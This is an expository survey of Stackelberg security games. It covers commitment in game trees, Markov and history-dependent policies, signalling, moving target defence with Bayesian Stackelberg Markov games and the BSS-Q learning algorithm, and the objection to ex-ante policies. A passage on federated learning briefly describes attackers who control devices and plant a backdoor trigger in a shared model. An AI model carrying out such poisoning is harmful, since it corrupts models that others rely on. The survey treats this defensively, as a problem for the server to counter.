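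The usual way to solve a game tree is backward induction, which starts with the last moves. If the thief returns the painting, the museum does best to refuse the reward. If the thief sells it, the museum does best to drop the case. The thief therefore gets 0 from returning the painting and 3 from selling it, so the thief sells and the museum loses 6.

A museum that can commit loses much less. It threatens to hunt the thief after a sale, which makes selling worth only 1 to the thief. It also promises to toss a coin if the thief returns the painting and pay the reward on heads, which makes returning it worth 1 as well. If the thief breaks ties in the museum's favour, the thief returns the painting and the museum's expected loss is 1.

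This plan is time-inconsistent, because the museum would later prefer not to carry out either part of it. Once the painting is back, paying the reward is a pure loss. After a sale, the hunt would only add to the museum's costs. The threat costs the museum nothing as long as it works, since the thief never sells, but the museum has to pay the promised reward half the time.

Backward induction does not find the plan because it chooses each response for its value at that point in the game, after the thief has moved. It therefore ignores the response's effect on the thief's choice.

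### Which game trees are tractable

Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, sets out a method that Letchford and Conitzer first published in 2010. It also works from the end of the tree to the start, but at each point it keeps the whole range of payoffs that the defender could bring about from there. In the museum's case, with the museum's payoff first, it goes as follows:

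1. After a return, the museum can bring about any mixture of (−2, 2) and (0, 0). After a sale, it can bring about any mixture of (−6, 3) and (−8, 1).
2. The harshest response to a sale leaves the thief with 1. The thief will therefore return the painting for any mixture worth at least 1 to it, which leaves those between (−1, 1) and (−2, 2).
3. The museum's best option is (−1, 1). Working forward again, the method reads off the coin toss and the threat that produce it.

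The running time is at most proportional to the number of decision points times the square of the number of end points. This speed depends on several features of the game, and Letchford shows what happens without each of them:

| Change to a two-player tree with visible moves and no chance | Finding the best mixed commitment |
|---|---|
| none | polynomial time |
| add a third player | NP-hard |
| add chance moves | NP-hard |
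| hide some moves | NP-hard |
| let several paths lead to the same position | NP-hard |
| stop the defender committing at some points | left open |

The optimal commitment is easier to compute when the defender cannot randomise. It can then be found in polynomial time in a game tree with any number of players, even when commitment at some points is costly or impossible.

The proof for chance moves uses the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The attacker first decides whether to enter the game. If it enters, one of several equally likely situations arises at random. For each situation, the defender can commit to a threat that forces the attacker to accept an outcome that is good for the defender and bad for the attacker. The attacker enters only if, given all the threats, it does at least as well on average as it would by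 staying out.

Suppose the attacker would lose 7 by staying out. The defender has three possible threats, with average gains to itself of 6, 4 and 3 and average losses to the attacker of 5, 4 and 3. The first threat gains the most but leaves no room for another, so the defender should use the other two, for a total gain of 7. It has to weigh the threats together, because each one uses up part of the loss the attacker will tolerate.

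Knapsack problems are easy to solve approximately, so this proof does not rule out a fast method that gets close to the best commitment. It shows that a sequence of moves can make the problem hard even when the defender knows the attacker's type. A hidden type makes it harder still, because it amounts to a chance move whose outcome the defender cannot see.

### What a policy without memory loses

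A patrol has no natural last move, and a tree listing every possible sequence of moves would be enormous. A stochastic game describes such a situation with a set of states, such as the possible positions of a patrol boat. In each round both players choose an action. The state and the two actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Later payoffs count for less, because a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1.

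A Markov policy for such a game is a table with one row of probabilities per state. Officers can follow it without tracking past events, whereas a history-dependent policy may need a separate instruction for every possible past. It would be convenient if a Markov policy were always enough for the defender.

Vorobeychik and Singh at first believed they had proved this. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* (2012), they mark the theorem as false and give a counterexample from Conitzer. At least one index of papers still carries the original abstract, which includes the false claim.

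Conitzer's game passes through three states in a fixed order. In the first, only the attacker's action matters. Action L gives the attacker a tiny gain and the defender a large loss, M, while action R gives both players 0. In the second state, the defender can make the attacker lose M or do nothing, and gets 0 either way. The game ends in the third state.

Under a Markov policy, the defender treats the attacker the same way in the second state whatever happened in the first. The attacker therefore plays L, and the defender loses M. A history-dependent defender punishes the attacker only after L, so the attacker plays R and the defender loses nothing. M can be any size, so the loss from using a Markov policy is unbounded.

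A Markov policy does worse here because the defender needs to remember one move. Time inconsistency is not the cause, since the defender can punish without reducing its own payoff. Splitting the second state in two, one for each earlier move, would make a Markov policy as good as any other in this game. How much a Markov policy loses therefore depends on what the states record. Vorobeychik and Singh propose a similar step for patrols, in which each state represents a short sequence of the defender's past moves. The number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the attacker's type were hidden, memory would have a second use, as it would for a guard who meets the same attacker twice.

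The false theorem was plausible because every stochastic game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies. The proof that this equilibrium exists relies on a player always having a Markov best response to a Markov policy. But a Stackelberg defender's policy need not be a best response to anything, as with the museum's promise to pay for a painting it already has.

Even the best Markov policy is hard to compute. Vorobeychik and Singh wrote an exact program for it, in which the defender's probabilities multiply the values of future states, and an approximate one that restricts each probability to a few fixed values. They tested both on 100 random games with two actions per player. With six states, the exact program took 1,964 seconds on average and the approximate one took 25. The exact program's solver found a feasible policy in only 80 per cent of the games, and the approximate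 program's policies had a higher average payoff (11.26 against 9.64).

The approximate program was also applied to a patrol boat guarding five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The boat cannot move directly between the two most valuable targets, so a patient attacker can wait until the boat commits to one and then strike safely. Against an attacker who dislikes risk, the boat should spread its visits over more targets. This matters less as the players become more patient, because an attacker willing to wait takes little risk anyway. Later work on moving target defence combined Markov policies with attackers of unknown type.

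### Solving one state at a time

Value iteration is a standard method for decision problems with states. For Stackelberg games, it starts with a guess at what each state is worth to each player. It then solves each state as a one-round Stackelberg game whose payoffs include the discounted worth of the next state. The results become the new guess, and the process repeats. If the values stop changing, the method has found a fixed point.

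Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, compared these fixed points with stationary equilibria. A stationary equilibrium pairs a single Markov policy that is best for the defender from every starting state with the attacker's best response. They proved that value iteration converges to such an equilibrium when the attacker's best response never depends on what later states are worth to it. This happens only if the attacker ignores the future or the attacker's actions don't affect the next state. The later journal version adds team games, in which both players want the same thing.

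Outside these classes, the method can fail in several ways. One of their examples has two states. Once the game reaches state 1, it stays there. In state 2, the defender chooses between two actions:

- If it is lenient, the attacker gains 1. The attacker can stay in state 2, which gives the defender 0, or leave for state 1, which gives the defender 1.
- If it is harsh, the attacker loses 2 and has to leave. The defender loses 2 if the attacker was leaving anyway, and 1 otherwise.

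In state 1, the defender can earn 2 in every round while the attacker gets 0, so the defender wants the attacker to leave state 2.

Suppose the defender's discount factor is 1/4. Its best Markov policy is to be harsh a third of the time for as long as the attacker stays. Staying is then worth nothing to the attacker, and it leaves at once, giving the defender a total payoff of 2/3. Value iteration instead settles on always being lenient, so the attacker stays forever and the defender gets 0.

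The method goes wrong because it treats the attacker's future payoff as fixed when it solves each round. An attacker who expects leniency later will stay unless the defender is certain to be harsh now, and being certain to be harsh in one round hurts this defender more than it helps. Moderate harshness in every round would remove the attacker's reason to stay, but a method that changes one round at a time cannot find that solution.

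The outcome depends on how much the defender cares about the future:

| Defender's discount factor | Stationary equilibrium | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/5 | does not exist | settles, with a payoff of 0 in state 2 |
| between 1/5 and 1/3 | exists | settles on a worse policy |
| above 1/3 | exists | cycles forever |

Below 1/5, no single policy is best from both states because of time inconsistency. A defender who starts in state 2 does best to lure the attacker into state 1 by promising it 1 per round there, although the defender loses 2 per round by doing so, but a defender who starts in state 1 has no reason to make that promise.

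A stationary equilibrium is defined by comparing the defender's policy only with other Markov policies, so its existence is also less reassuring than it may seem. In Conitzer's game, the players' actions do not affect the next state, so a stationary equilibrium exists and value iteration finds it, but the defender still loses M.

Zero-sum games avoid these problems. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, proved that such games always have a recursive Stackelberg equilibrium, which uses Markov policies and remains an equilibrium from every state. Value iteration computes it in polynomial time. In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender equally, so the harshest threat is the move the defender would choose anyway. For the same reason, a promise that benefits the attacker is never worth making. The airport's checkpoint game was not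 zero-sum, so it lacks this guarantee.

### Telling the attacker something during play

A defender can also commit to sending signals about its own actions. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) showed that this does not raise the defender's payoff against a single attacker of known type in a one-round game. Each signal gives the attacker a belief about what the defender will do. The defender's expected payoff is an average over the signals, so at least one signal gives a payoff no lower than that average. The defender could do as well without signals by committing to the action probabilities that this signal implies.

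The argument breaks down when the attacker moves more than once. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, give an example in three steps, with the defender's payoff first:

| Step | Player | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attacker | stop (0, 2) or go on |
| 2 | attacker | stop (2, 1) or go on |
| 3 | defender | be generous (0, 3) or strict (0, 0) |

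The defender gains only if the attacker stops at step 2. Without signals, the defender cannot make this happen, because it must be generous at least two-thirds of the time to get the attacker past step 1, and the attacker then continues at step 2 too.

Suppose the defender tosses a coin in advance to choose between generous and strict, and tells the attacker the result just before step 2. If the defender will be generous, the attacker continues and gets 3. If the defender will be strict, the attacker stops and gets 1. The attacker gets 2 on average, which is just enough for it to continue past step 1, and the defender gets 1 on average.

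The timing is essential. An attacker who hears before step 1 that the defender will be strict stops immediately. An attacker who hears only after step 2 expects 1.5 from going on, less than the 2 it can get by stopping at step 1. The defender gets nothing in either case.

Signals can make the computation easier too. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment in a stochastic game is NP-hard, with or without signals, when the defender's strategy is Markov or remembers a fixed number of rounds. With unlimited memory, the problem remains NP-hard without signals, but a defender who can send them at the right moments can approximate the best commitment in polynomial time. The algorithm modifies QPACE, an earlier method for finding correlated equilibria. Like the method for game trees, it keeps a set of achievable payoffs for each state instead of a single value.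 *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) notes that such hardness results have led researchers to favour models in which players receive each recommendation only when they reach the move it concerns.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues tested how much commitment adds in random stochastic games by comparing three outcomes: the best commitment with signals, the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, and a correlated equilibrium that divides the gains evenly. The leader's payoffs in the first two were close, and both were well above the third. Most of the leader's advantage therefore came from being able to choose among equilibria, particularly when the players cared about the future. The advantage from commitment also shrank as the number of actions grew. These results are a rough guide to security, where the two sides' interests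 conflict more than they do in random games.

### Separate signals for each type

Signals can also help in a single round if different listeners receive different ones. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, a wildlife manager wants a lion to come into the open. The lion avoids people, and a photographer will stay at home unless the lion is easy to find. The manager tosses a coin to choose one of two sites and privately directs the lion to the other. The lion comes out safely, and the photographer, who learns nothing, stays at home.

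In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman and colleagues (2016) let the leader send each follower type its own signal. The leader can do this if it learns the type after choosing its action but before the follower responds, or if it can reach each type separately without knowing which one is present. For instance, if fare dodgers on a railway differ in where they start, a separate announcement at each station sends each type its own signal.

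The main example is a firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm has one research team, and gets a payoff of 1 if the start-up stays out and 0 otherwise. A start-up with product 1 stays out if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the team is working on that product. For product 2, the threshold is 1/2. The two thresholds add up to more than 1, so without signals the firm can deter only one type, and its best payoff is 0.55.

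With signals, the firm assigns its team to each product half the time. It tells the second type nothing, and that type stays out. To the first type, it sends "stay out" whenever the team is on product 1 and half the time when the team is on product 2. On hearing this signal, the first type puts the probability that the team is on product 1 at exactly 2/3, so it stays out. It hears the signal three times in four, so the firm's payoff is 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45, or about 0.86. (Xu and colleagues print 0.875, which would be right for equally common types.)

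If the firm has to ask the start-up for its type, this scheme fails, because the second type would claim to be the first to get the more informative signal. Xu and colleagues found another policy under which both types report honestly. This policy sometimes leaves the research team idle, but with the stated probabilities it still gives the firm about 0.78.

Xu and colleagues proved that a defender can find the best combination of policy and signals in polynomial time by solving a single linear program, whether or not the attacker has to report its type. Without signals, the problem is NP-hard. The linear program is closely related to those used in DOBSS and its successors, but none of its variables has to be 0 or 1, because a type that receives signals can respond differently to each.

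HUNTER's easier problem, which lets the defender split its policy differently against each type, describes the same situation. In the HUNTER example, the defender could achieve the upper limit of 0.560 with private signals, compared with 0.507 without them.

Signals do not help the defender in zero-sum games, where any information helps the attacker at the defender's expense, or when every type receives the same signal. They also would not reduce the guard's expected loss of 0.45 in the two-target example. In security games with many guards and targets, finding the best signals is again NP-hard in general, because the number of ways to place the guards can grow exponentially with the number of targets.

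A leader that sends signals must also commit to how it chooses them. After assigning its team to product 2, the firm would always like to send "stay out", but a start-up that expected this would ignore the signal. Xu and colleagues argue that a leader who meets many followers over time has reason to keep to its signalling scheme, because followers can learn how its signals relate to its actions and the leader wants them to keep believing the signals.

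## 2016 to 2020: moving target defence and the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game

Bucarey and colleagues studied stochastic games with many rounds but only one type of attacker. Defenders of computer systems face several types, and their choices now affect what they can easily do later, so they need a model with both many rounds and several attacker types. Researchers developed one for moving target defence.

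An attacker can often study a website before attacking it. Moving target defence reduces this advantage by changing parts of the system from time to time, such as its software or network addresses, so that what the attacker has learned may be out of date by the time of the attack. Each change uses resources and can interrupt the service, so the defender needs a policy for choosing which version to run next.

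### A web application with four versions

In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built a web application that can run in Python or PHP, with either a MySQL or a PostgreSQL database, giving four configurations. The defender commits to a probability for each configuration, and attackers can learn these probabilities by watching the system.

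The attacks came from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. The researchers used entries from January 2013 to August 2016 and defined three attacker types, the least skilled being the "script kiddie":

| Type | Prior | Expertise, out of 10 | Available attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | 0.15 | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 34 |
| Database hacker | 0.35 | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 269 |
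| Mainstream hacker | 0.50 | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 48 |

If an attack works on the current configuration, the defender loses the attack's impact score and the attacker gains the attack's base score, which combines impact with ease of use. Otherwise both get 0. Security experts around the world maintain these scores, so the defender does not have to estimate every payoff the way the experts at Los Angeles airport did.

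An attacker type can use an attack if it knows the affected software and its expertise is at least as high as the attack's exploitability score. This rule looks doubtful because Sengupta and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a difficult attack, but the formula they give assigns higher scores to attacks that work over the internet or need no user account than to those that need physical access or several accounts. The rule may therefore let the least skilled attackers use some of the hardest attacks.

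The best commitment in this model is to use each of the two PostgreSQL configurations half the time. Its expected payoff is −3.25, compared with −5 for using all four configurations equally.

The researchers also tested errors in the prior by raising or lowering each type's probability by up to 100 per cent. Misjudging the probability of the database hacker or the mainstream hacker did no harm, but underestimating the probability of the script kiddie led to a policy far from the best. In the published version, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2017), they call it a strong assumption that a defender can specify the prior accurately.

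### Why switching costs do not fit a one-stage game

Switching only the language costs 2 in this model, switching only the database costs 5 or 6, and switching both costs 9 or 10. Sengupta and colleagues subtracted the expected cost from the defender's payoff:

Expected switching cost = Σi Σj K(i, j) · x(i) · x(j)

Here K(i, j) is the cost of moving from configuration i to configuration j, and x(i) and x(j) are their probabilities. The best commitment has an expected cost of 1 per period, compared with 4.25 for the uniform policy.

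Multiplying the probabilities makes the problem much harder to solve, so the researchers replaced the products with approximate values. This approximation could lead the solver to choose a worse policy. In one test, they raised the cost of moving between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10, and the solver changed to the uniform policy once switching costs had a weight of 0.4 or more. But the old policy was safer, and its switching cost by the exact formula was lower, at 5 per period compared with 5.25 for the uniform policy.

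The formula also assumes that the defender chooses each configuration independently of the current one. Suppose the defender keeps its current configuration nine times in ten and otherwise switches to the other PostgreSQL configuration. It still spends half its time in each, but the switching cost falls from 1 to 0.2 per period. However, an attacker who can see the current configuration now has a 90 per cent chance of guessing the next one. To weigh the lower switching cost against this risk, the defender needs a policy that depends on the current configuration, which a one-stage game does not include.

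### Adding states to the Bayesian game

Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, proposed a model that does include it. A Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game has the following parts:

- a finite set of states
- for each state s, a prior p(θ | s) over the attacker types θ
- the actions available to the defender and to each type in each state
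- the probability of each next state, given the current state, the attacker's type and both players' actions
- payoffs for the defender and for each type, which depend on the state and both actions
- a discount factor γ, which is the same for all players

The defender commits to a Markov policy, and each attacker type plays a best response to it. Once that policy is fixed, each type faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it never needs to randomise.

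In the web application, the state is the current configuration and the defender's action is the next one, so the payoff includes the switching cost. The prior is the same in all four states, but it could vary in other applications. For example, the probability of a skilled attacker might be higher in a state where an intruder already controls a server.

Types can also represent an attacker's possible beliefs about how the system is set up, rather than skills and aims. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use them this way in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*.

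### Learning the policy in a simulator

Few experts could supply every payoff and transition probability in such a game. Sengupta and Kambhampati therefore used reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error. Their algorithm, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning (BSS-Q), keeps one table of Q-values for each attacker type and another for the defender against that type. A Q-value estimates the total discounted payoff a player will get if the two sides take a given pair of actions in a given state and then follow their current policies.

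The algorithm has 13 lines:

1. **Lines 1 and 2** list the inputs and outputs. The inputs are the known parts of the game, a simulator, a learning rate α and the number of episodes. The outputs are policies for the defender and every attacker type.
2. **Lines 3 to 5** start an episode in one of the possible starting states. The episode continues until it reaches a final state or a maximum length.
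3. **Line 6** draws an attacker type from the prior for the current state.
4. **Line 7** chooses an action for the defender and one for the attacker. Both usually follow their current policies, but with a small probability ε they try a random action.
5. **Line 8** sends these actions to the simulator, which returns both payoffs and the next state.
6. **Line 9** updates the defender's Q-value for this type and pair of actions. The new value is (1 − α) times the old value, plus α times the sum of the payoff just received and γV. Here V is the defender's current estimate of what the next state is worth.
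7. **Line 10** does the same for the attacker.
8. **Line 11** treats the Q-values in the current state as the payoffs of a one-round Bayesian Stackelberg game and solves it. The solution gives every player a new policy and a new value for that state.
9. **Lines 12 and 13** close the two loops.

Suppose the old Q-value is −4, the defender receives a reward of −6, and it values the next state at −5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the new Q-value is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−6 − 4), or −4.6.

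Line 11 has to include all the types, even though only one has just acted, because a change in the defender's policy may lead the others to switch attacks. Even so, a compact program like DOBSS could solve the game in less than a second when there were more than 300 attacks.

The simulator also makes line 10 possible. A real attacker would not tell the defender what it gained, but the defender can look up the payoffs of an attacker it is simulating.

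Because line 6 draws a new type at every step, an attack doesn't help the defender predict who will attack next. This assumption suits a website with many unrelated attackers better than a network with one persistent intruder. The Q-values are slightly inconsistent with it, because each attacker type plans as if it will still be present in the next state, while the defender's estimate for that state averages over all the types again.

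### Results for the web application

Sengupta and Kambhampati tested BSS-Q on the four configurations and three attacker types of the earlier model. They ran six trials with a discount factor of 0.8 and an exploration rate ε that fell from 0.1 to 0.05. They compared it with four other methods:

| Method | How it works | Average time for one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | chooses every configuration equally often | 84 seconds |
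| One-stage optimum | uses the commitment from the earlier model | 84 seconds |
| Bayesian EXP-Q | learns from its own rewards, weighted by the type probabilities | 225 seconds |
| Bayesian Nash-Q | solves for a Nash equilibrium at each step | more than an hour |
| BSS-Q | solves for a Stackelberg equilibrium at each step | 151 seconds |

BSS-Q obtained higher rewards than the uniform policy in all four states. EXP-Q also found an optimal policy in states 0 and 1, which the one-stage optimum never visits. In states 2 and 3, BSS-Q outperformed EXP-Q, which did badly because it does not anticipate the attackers' responses. Whenever EXP-Q moved towards a configuration that had given high rewards, the attackers changed their attacks to lower those rewards. In one of these two states, even the uniform policy did better than EXP-Q. Bayesian Nash-Q was too slow to include in the comparison of rewards.

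In states 2 and 3, BSS-Q's reward was close to 0, the highest possible. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier model. Attacks do not affect the next configuration, so each attacker type chooses its best attack for the current step. With the earlier payoffs, no commitment could give the defender an average of more than −3.25 per step, even if switching were free. The simulator may have scored attacks differently, or the simulated attackers may not yet have found their best attacks. The second explanation fits a sudden drop in BSS-Q's reward in state 1 around episode 70, which Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute to two attacker types discovering powerful attacks in one trial.

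In *Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications*, Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2022) later tested the policies on artificial web applications with flaws from the same database, simulating four kinds of attacker behaviour. The simpler one-stage optimum clearly outperformed BSS-Q, which they attributed to BSS-Q not having converged after 25 episodes. Their own method keeps a running estimate of each configuration's reward, adds random noise, subtracts the switching cost and picks the highest result. It performed about as well as the one-stage optimum, even though it had no prior and no knowledge of the flaws.

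States can also represent switching problems that a single switching cost cannot. In a further experiment, Sengupta and Kambhampati let a switch fail, leaving the system in its old configuration, if it would slow the service too much. Switches with higher costs failed more often. BSS-Q again beat the uniform policy, and beat EXP-Q in three of the four states.

### Detecting an intruder in a network

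In the second test, an intruder moves through a cloud network, starting with ordinary user access to one server. The game ends when the intruder gains administrator access to a file server. In each of the three earlier states, the defender chooses which intrusion detection system to run, if any, and the intruder chooses an exploit. If the defender detects the exploit, it gets a reward that depends on how much effort the exploit took. If not, the intruder gains access to another machine or more control over the same one. Detection systems also use bandwidth, memory or processing power, which lowers the defender's payoff.

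Over ten trials of 100 episodes each, BSS-Q beat the uniform policy and EXP-Q in at least one of the three states. It did slightly better than Nash-Q in one state and about equally well in the others. The game has only one attacker type, so the experiment tests the Stackelberg and Markov parts of the model but not the Bayesian part, the prior over attacker types.

### Does the algorithm find the equilibrium?

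Sengupta and Kambhampati say that a set of policies is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game exactly when it is one in every state's one-round game, with the Q-values as payoffs. They argue that if the policy in some state were not an equilibrium of that state's game, the defender could switch to one and do better. But they hold the attackers' future payoffs fixed, as in value iteration, although a new policy could change them.

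Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, describe a game that shows the problem. It has one attacker type and two states with identical rules. The following version uses specific numbers, with a discount factor of 0.8 for both players:

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | stay | 1 | 0 | same |
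| lenient | leave | 0 | 1 | other |
| harsh | either | 0 | −2 | other |

If the defender is lenient in both states, the attacker leaves in every round and the defender gets nothing. Suppose instead that the defender is lenient in state 1 and harsh in state 2. By leaving state 1, the attacker would gain 1 now but lose 2 in the next round, which is worth 1.6 after discounting, so it stays. The defender's total payoff is 5 if the game starts in state 1 and 4 if it starts in state 2. If the defender is harsh in state 1 and lenient in state 2, it gets 4 from state 1 and 5 from state 2. No Markov policy gives it 5 from both, so none is best from every starting state.

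Both policies still pass the state-by-state test, because the defender cannot gain by changing its behaviour in either state while future payoffs are held fixed. A defender who starts in state 2 could therefore settle on the policy worth 4 although the other is worth 5, so an equilibrium in every state's game does not guarantee an equilibrium of the whole game.

The proof that BSS-Q converges has a related gap. Sengupta and Kambhampati argue that the updates form a contraction, which means each update brings any two sets of Q-values closer together. A contraction has only one set of values that the updates leave unchanged. But the game above has two, one for each policy, if the defender is harsh whenever it is indifferent. They miss this because they use the same attacker responses for both sets of Q-values, although a small change in an attacker's expectations can change its response. They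 also calculate the attacker's value as if the defender chose the policy that is best for the attacker.

Kudo and Akimoto proved that when solving the game state by state does converge, it finds the best policy against an attacker whose expectations about the future never change. They also proposed an algorithm that accepts a new policy only if the defender does at least as well from every state after the attacker has adjusted to it. The defender's payoff therefore never falls during the search. However, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a policy that no other policy improves on in every state only if the defender cares solely about the current round.

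How much this matters depends on the application. In the web application, the defender alone chooses the next configuration, which meets one of Bucarey and colleagues' conditions for solving the game state by state. Having several attacker types makes no difference, because each picks its best attack for the current step. In the intrusion-detection game, a successful exploit changes the state, so the guarantee does not apply. Neither experiment tested the harder case of several attacker types that can affect the state.

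Even in the web application, the guarantee covers only Markov policies. To justify this restriction, Sengupta and Kambhampati cite a theorem by Vorobeychik and Singh that Conitzer's counterexample disproved. The players' actions do not affect the next state in the counterexample or in the web application, so a defender who remembers past attacks might also do better in the web application.

### A prior that stays fixed

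BSS-Q never changes the type probabilities. Sengupta and Kambhampati explain that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attacks, which they consider nearly impossible to get from real attackers. The defender instead trains against simulated attackers drawn from its own prior, so it cannot learn from them whether the prior is right.

A footnote makes an exception for a defender who can interact with real attackers. Such a defender should update the type probabilities by Bayes' rule after observing each action and payoff.

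In the web application, a single attack could reveal much about the attacker's type. Under the best one-stage commitment, the script kiddie and the mainstream hacker use the same attack, while the database hacker uses a different one. If the defender sees the shared attack, the probability of the database hacker drops from 0.35 to 0, and the probability of the mainstream hacker rises from 0.50 to about 0.77 (0.50/0.65). If the same attacker then returns, a defender who keeps the original prior would still be protecting the system against the database hacker, a type the first attack had ruled out.

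Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense With Dynamic Threat Modeling*, developed a defence that does keep updating its estimates of how common each attacker type is. It counts the successful attacks by each type and can give recent ones more weight. It divides each count by the type's success rate, since a type whose attacks usually fail would otherwise seem too rare. Ten successes count as 20 attacks for a type that succeeds half the time, and as 100 for one that succeeds a tenth of the time. When the system detects unusual activity, the defender recalculates its policy from the latest estimates.

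This method does not need the attackers' payoffs, but it does not work out how attackers would respond to a new policy. Bose and colleagues proved that no strategy with at least two configurations can do well against every attacker who adapts to it. Some adaptive attacker will cause regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, compared with keeping the best single configuration throughout. For example, an attacker might do harm in every later round unless the defender happens to start with one particular configuration, which the defender discovers only after the first choice can no longer be changed.

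## From 2023: the objection that an ex-ante policy ignores what the attacker reveals

The web application's defender keeps its original prior even after an attack has ruled out one of the types. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) raised this weakness as a general objection to the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*. They studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device improves the model on its own data and returns the changes, which the server combines into a new model.

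An attacker who controls some of the devices can return harmful changes to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor so that the model misclassifies any input containing a hidden trigger. Pan and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game with the server as the defender. The attacker's type specifies its methods and how many devices it controls. The server does not know which devices are malicious, but each new model carries traces of the attacker's goal.

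### What the objection covers

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues point out that the defender computes its equilibrium policy ex ante, from the prior alone, and keeps it for the whole game. The attacker's moves reveal something about its type, but the defender makes no proper use of this information and so does not adapt at what game theorists call the interim stage.

They also describe the policy as aimed at a "representative" attacker, an average of all types. This is slightly misleading, because the guard with two targets never prepares for an attacker halfway between A and B. The main objection doesn't depend on this description.

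Whether the objection applies depends on what a fixed policy can contain. It clearly applies to Pan and colleagues' model, where the server's policy depends only on the current state. It less obviously applies to a defender who commits in advance to a history-dependent policy, because that policy can already include a different response to each move the attacker might make.

### Updating a belief

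To use what the attacker reveals, the defender can keep a belief, which gives each type a probability and changes as evidence arrives. The belief starts out equal to the prior. After each round, Pan and colleagues update it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π(a | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a, d) / Σφ b(φ) · π(a | s, φ) · T(s′ | s, a, d)

- b(θ) is the probability of type θ before the round, and b′(θ) is its probability afterwards.
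- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that type θ chooses action a in state s.
- T(s′ | s, a, d) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the attacker chooses a and the defender chooses d.
- Σφ means "add up over all types φ".

Suppose the guard initially puts the probability that the attacker is type A at 0.6, and knows that type A strikes target 1 nine times in ten and type B two times in ten. After an attack on target 1, the probability of type A rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or about 0.87. After an attack on target 2, it falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.32), or about 0.16.

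When the defender can see the attacker's action, T is the same for every type and cancels out. But the server in federated learning sees only the new model, so it must add up the probabilities of all the harmful changes that could have produced it.

The formula also requires the defender to know how each type behaves. An attacker that expects the defender to update may change its behaviour to influence the belief, which changes what the same attack implies about the attacker's type. The correct belief therefore depends on the attacker's policy, which depends on how the defender will use that belief.

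### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The standard solution to this circularity is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has to meet three conditions:

- The defender's policy, which depends on the current state and belief, is optimal given the attacker's policy.
- Each attacker type's policy is a best response to the defender's policy, taking into account how its moves will affect later beliefs.
- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule, using the policies that the attacker types really have. If the attacker makes a move that no type was expected to make, the formula would divide by zero, so the belief has to come from somewhere else.

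Neither player commits to anything. The defender's policy must be optimal in every state and for every belief, which rules out promises like the museum's reward for a painting it already has.

Pan and colleagues accept that a perfect Bayesian equilibrium would let the defender use what the attacker reveals, but they consider it impractical. In federated learning, the state includes all the parameters of a neural network, so the sum in the formula becomes an integral over a very high-dimensional space. Approximating it with a grid is infeasible, since even 20 parameters with ten possible values each would give 10²⁰ combinations. They add that computing equilibria is NP-hard in games with incomplete information, and that finding perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games is still an open problem, with some progress on two-stage games.

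The first argument is convincing for neural networks but weak for a guard with two targets. The second does not favour the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, which is also NP-hard to compute. Methods for some finite games with many stages existed before 2023, including one co-developed by Quanyan Zhu, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Pan and colleagues propose a policy that the server adjusts during play without calculating beliefs.

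### The guard meets the same attacker twice

The guard example is small enough to test the objection by hand. Suppose the same attacker strikes twice, each side adds up its payoffs from both rounds, and the guard sees which target the attacker chose in the first round. As before, the attacker is of type A with probability 0.6, an indifferent attacker does what is best for the guard, and x is the probability that the guard covers target 1.

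| Guard's approach | x in round 1 | x after an attack on target 1 | x after an attack on target 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the one-round policy | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.90 |
| Update, against a short-sighted attacker | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.70 |
| Update, against an attacker who anticipates it | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.30 |
| Commit to the best plan for both rounds | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/12 | 49/60, or about 0.82 |

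A guard who repeats the one-round policy loses 0.45 in each round, or 0.90 in total.

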